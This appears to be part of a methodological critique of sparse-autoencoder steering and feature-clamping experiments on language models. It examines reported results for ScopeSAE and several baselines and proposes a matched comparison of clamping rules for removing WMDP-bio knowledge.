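The edits in the first two columns should improve responses, and those in the last two should make them worse. Only ScopeSAE's results follow this pattern. Part of the gap may come from discarding the reconstruction error when generating the edited responses. Even without steering, this raises next-token loss by 0.10 for TopK and lowers it by 0.20 for ScopeSAE. The TopK edits therefore start at a disadvantage against the original model, which is consistent with their winning no more than half the comparisons in any column.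 This disadvantage can't explain why ScopeSAE's edits also make responses worse when they should. Comparing each edited response with one from the unedited reconstruction would remove the disadvantage.

With the stated 50 comparisons, every percentage should be an even number. The baselines' percentages all are, but none of ScopeSAE's are, so ScopeSAE's must come from a different number of comparisons. The standard error with 50 comparisons is about 7 points, so many of the baselines' results are hard to distinguish from chance.

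ScopeSAE is also weak evidence for editing one feature at several layers. In a sample of 100 features, 87 drew all their selected activations from a single layer. The method mostly finds a suitable layer for each feature, so its edits are closer to well-chosen one-layer edits than to cumulative editing.

### When the strength doubles

Zeng and colleagues then raised the strength from 10 to 20 and divided each side effect at 20 by its value at 10. ScopeSAE's activations have a length of about 45 after normalisation, so edits at strengths 10 and 20 are roughly 22% and 44% as long as the activation.

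| Side effect | ScopeSAE | TopK | RouteSAE | ReLU | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | 1.60 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Change in entropy | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 2.08 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Top prediction preserved | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. The values in the last two rows don't fit their definitions. Cosine similarity to the unedited activation and the share of unchanged top predictions should both fall as damage grows, so a value above 1 would mean the stronger edit did less damage. The values probably measure the loss of similarity and the share of changed predictions.

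ScopeSAE has the smallest increase in every row, but the increase doesn't show the starting level. A perplexity ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 whether it rises from 1.1 to 1.76 or from 10 to 16, but the model can still write coherent text only in the first case. Doubling the strength also doesn't match the autoencoders on effect, because the same strength may change behaviour much more with one than with another.

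The result does show why a test at one strength is unreliable. Suppose the perplexity ratio at strength 10 is 1.05 for TopK and 1.5 for ScopeSAE, so TopK looks safer. With the measured increases, doubling the strength would give 4.6 for TopK and 2.4 for ScopeSAE, and ScopeSAE would look safer.

### A matched comparison of the three clamping rules

To compare zeroing, unconditional negative clamping and conditional clamping, a researcher would vary the strength of each and compare them where they remove the same amount. For the two negative clamps, the researcher can vary the clamp value. Zeroing has only one clamp value, but its strength can be varied by removing different numbers of features, as in Luo and colleagues' ablations. The negative clamps should then be tested with the same range of feature sets, or differences in coverage would be mistaken for differences between the rules.

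The target could be a WMDP-bio accuracy of 30% while the model still writes coherent text. If zeroing never reaches that target, the researcher should report this and compare the damage at a weaker target that all three rules can reach. The strengths should be chosen on one set of questions and the damage measured on another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise confirms its chosen settings on held-out data, which keeps a setting from looking best by chance.

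Matching on total disturbance would be unfair to the unconditional clamp for the same reason it was unfair to all-layer steering. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on 4 of 1,000 tokens, a conditional clamp to −20 moves the activations by a total of 96. Because an unconditional clamp also acts on the other 996 tokens, it could go no lower than −0.08 with the same total, which would have almost exactly the same effect as zeroing. Disturbance is still worth reporting, separately for tokens where the feature fires and tokens where it doesn't.

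After matching on removal, the researcher compares fluency and damage to performance on benign tasks. MMLU alone is a poor measure of that damage. When Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 random features from Gemma 2 9B, MMLU accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 70.0% to 38.3%. A model can apparently still choose the right multiple-choice answer after losing much of its ability to work through a problem. The tasks should also include ordinary biology, where a conditional clamp is most likely to activate by mistake. Yang and colleagues found that steering methods ranked differently on different side-effect measures, so separate scores are more useful than an average.

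A developer who can tolerate only a fixed loss of fluency can instead compare how much each rule removes within that limit. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies one strength across layers and leaves a comparison at matched perplexity or capability to future work.

The same procedure extends to several layers if each rule's best single layer is used as its baseline. Testing three rules at six strengths each, at one layer and at one fixed set of layers, takes 36 runs for the main sweep. The multi-layer runs need a shared strength, preferably relative to the length of the activation at each layer. Tuning each layer separately would mean trying more settings for the multi-layer edits, making it more likely that one does well by chance.
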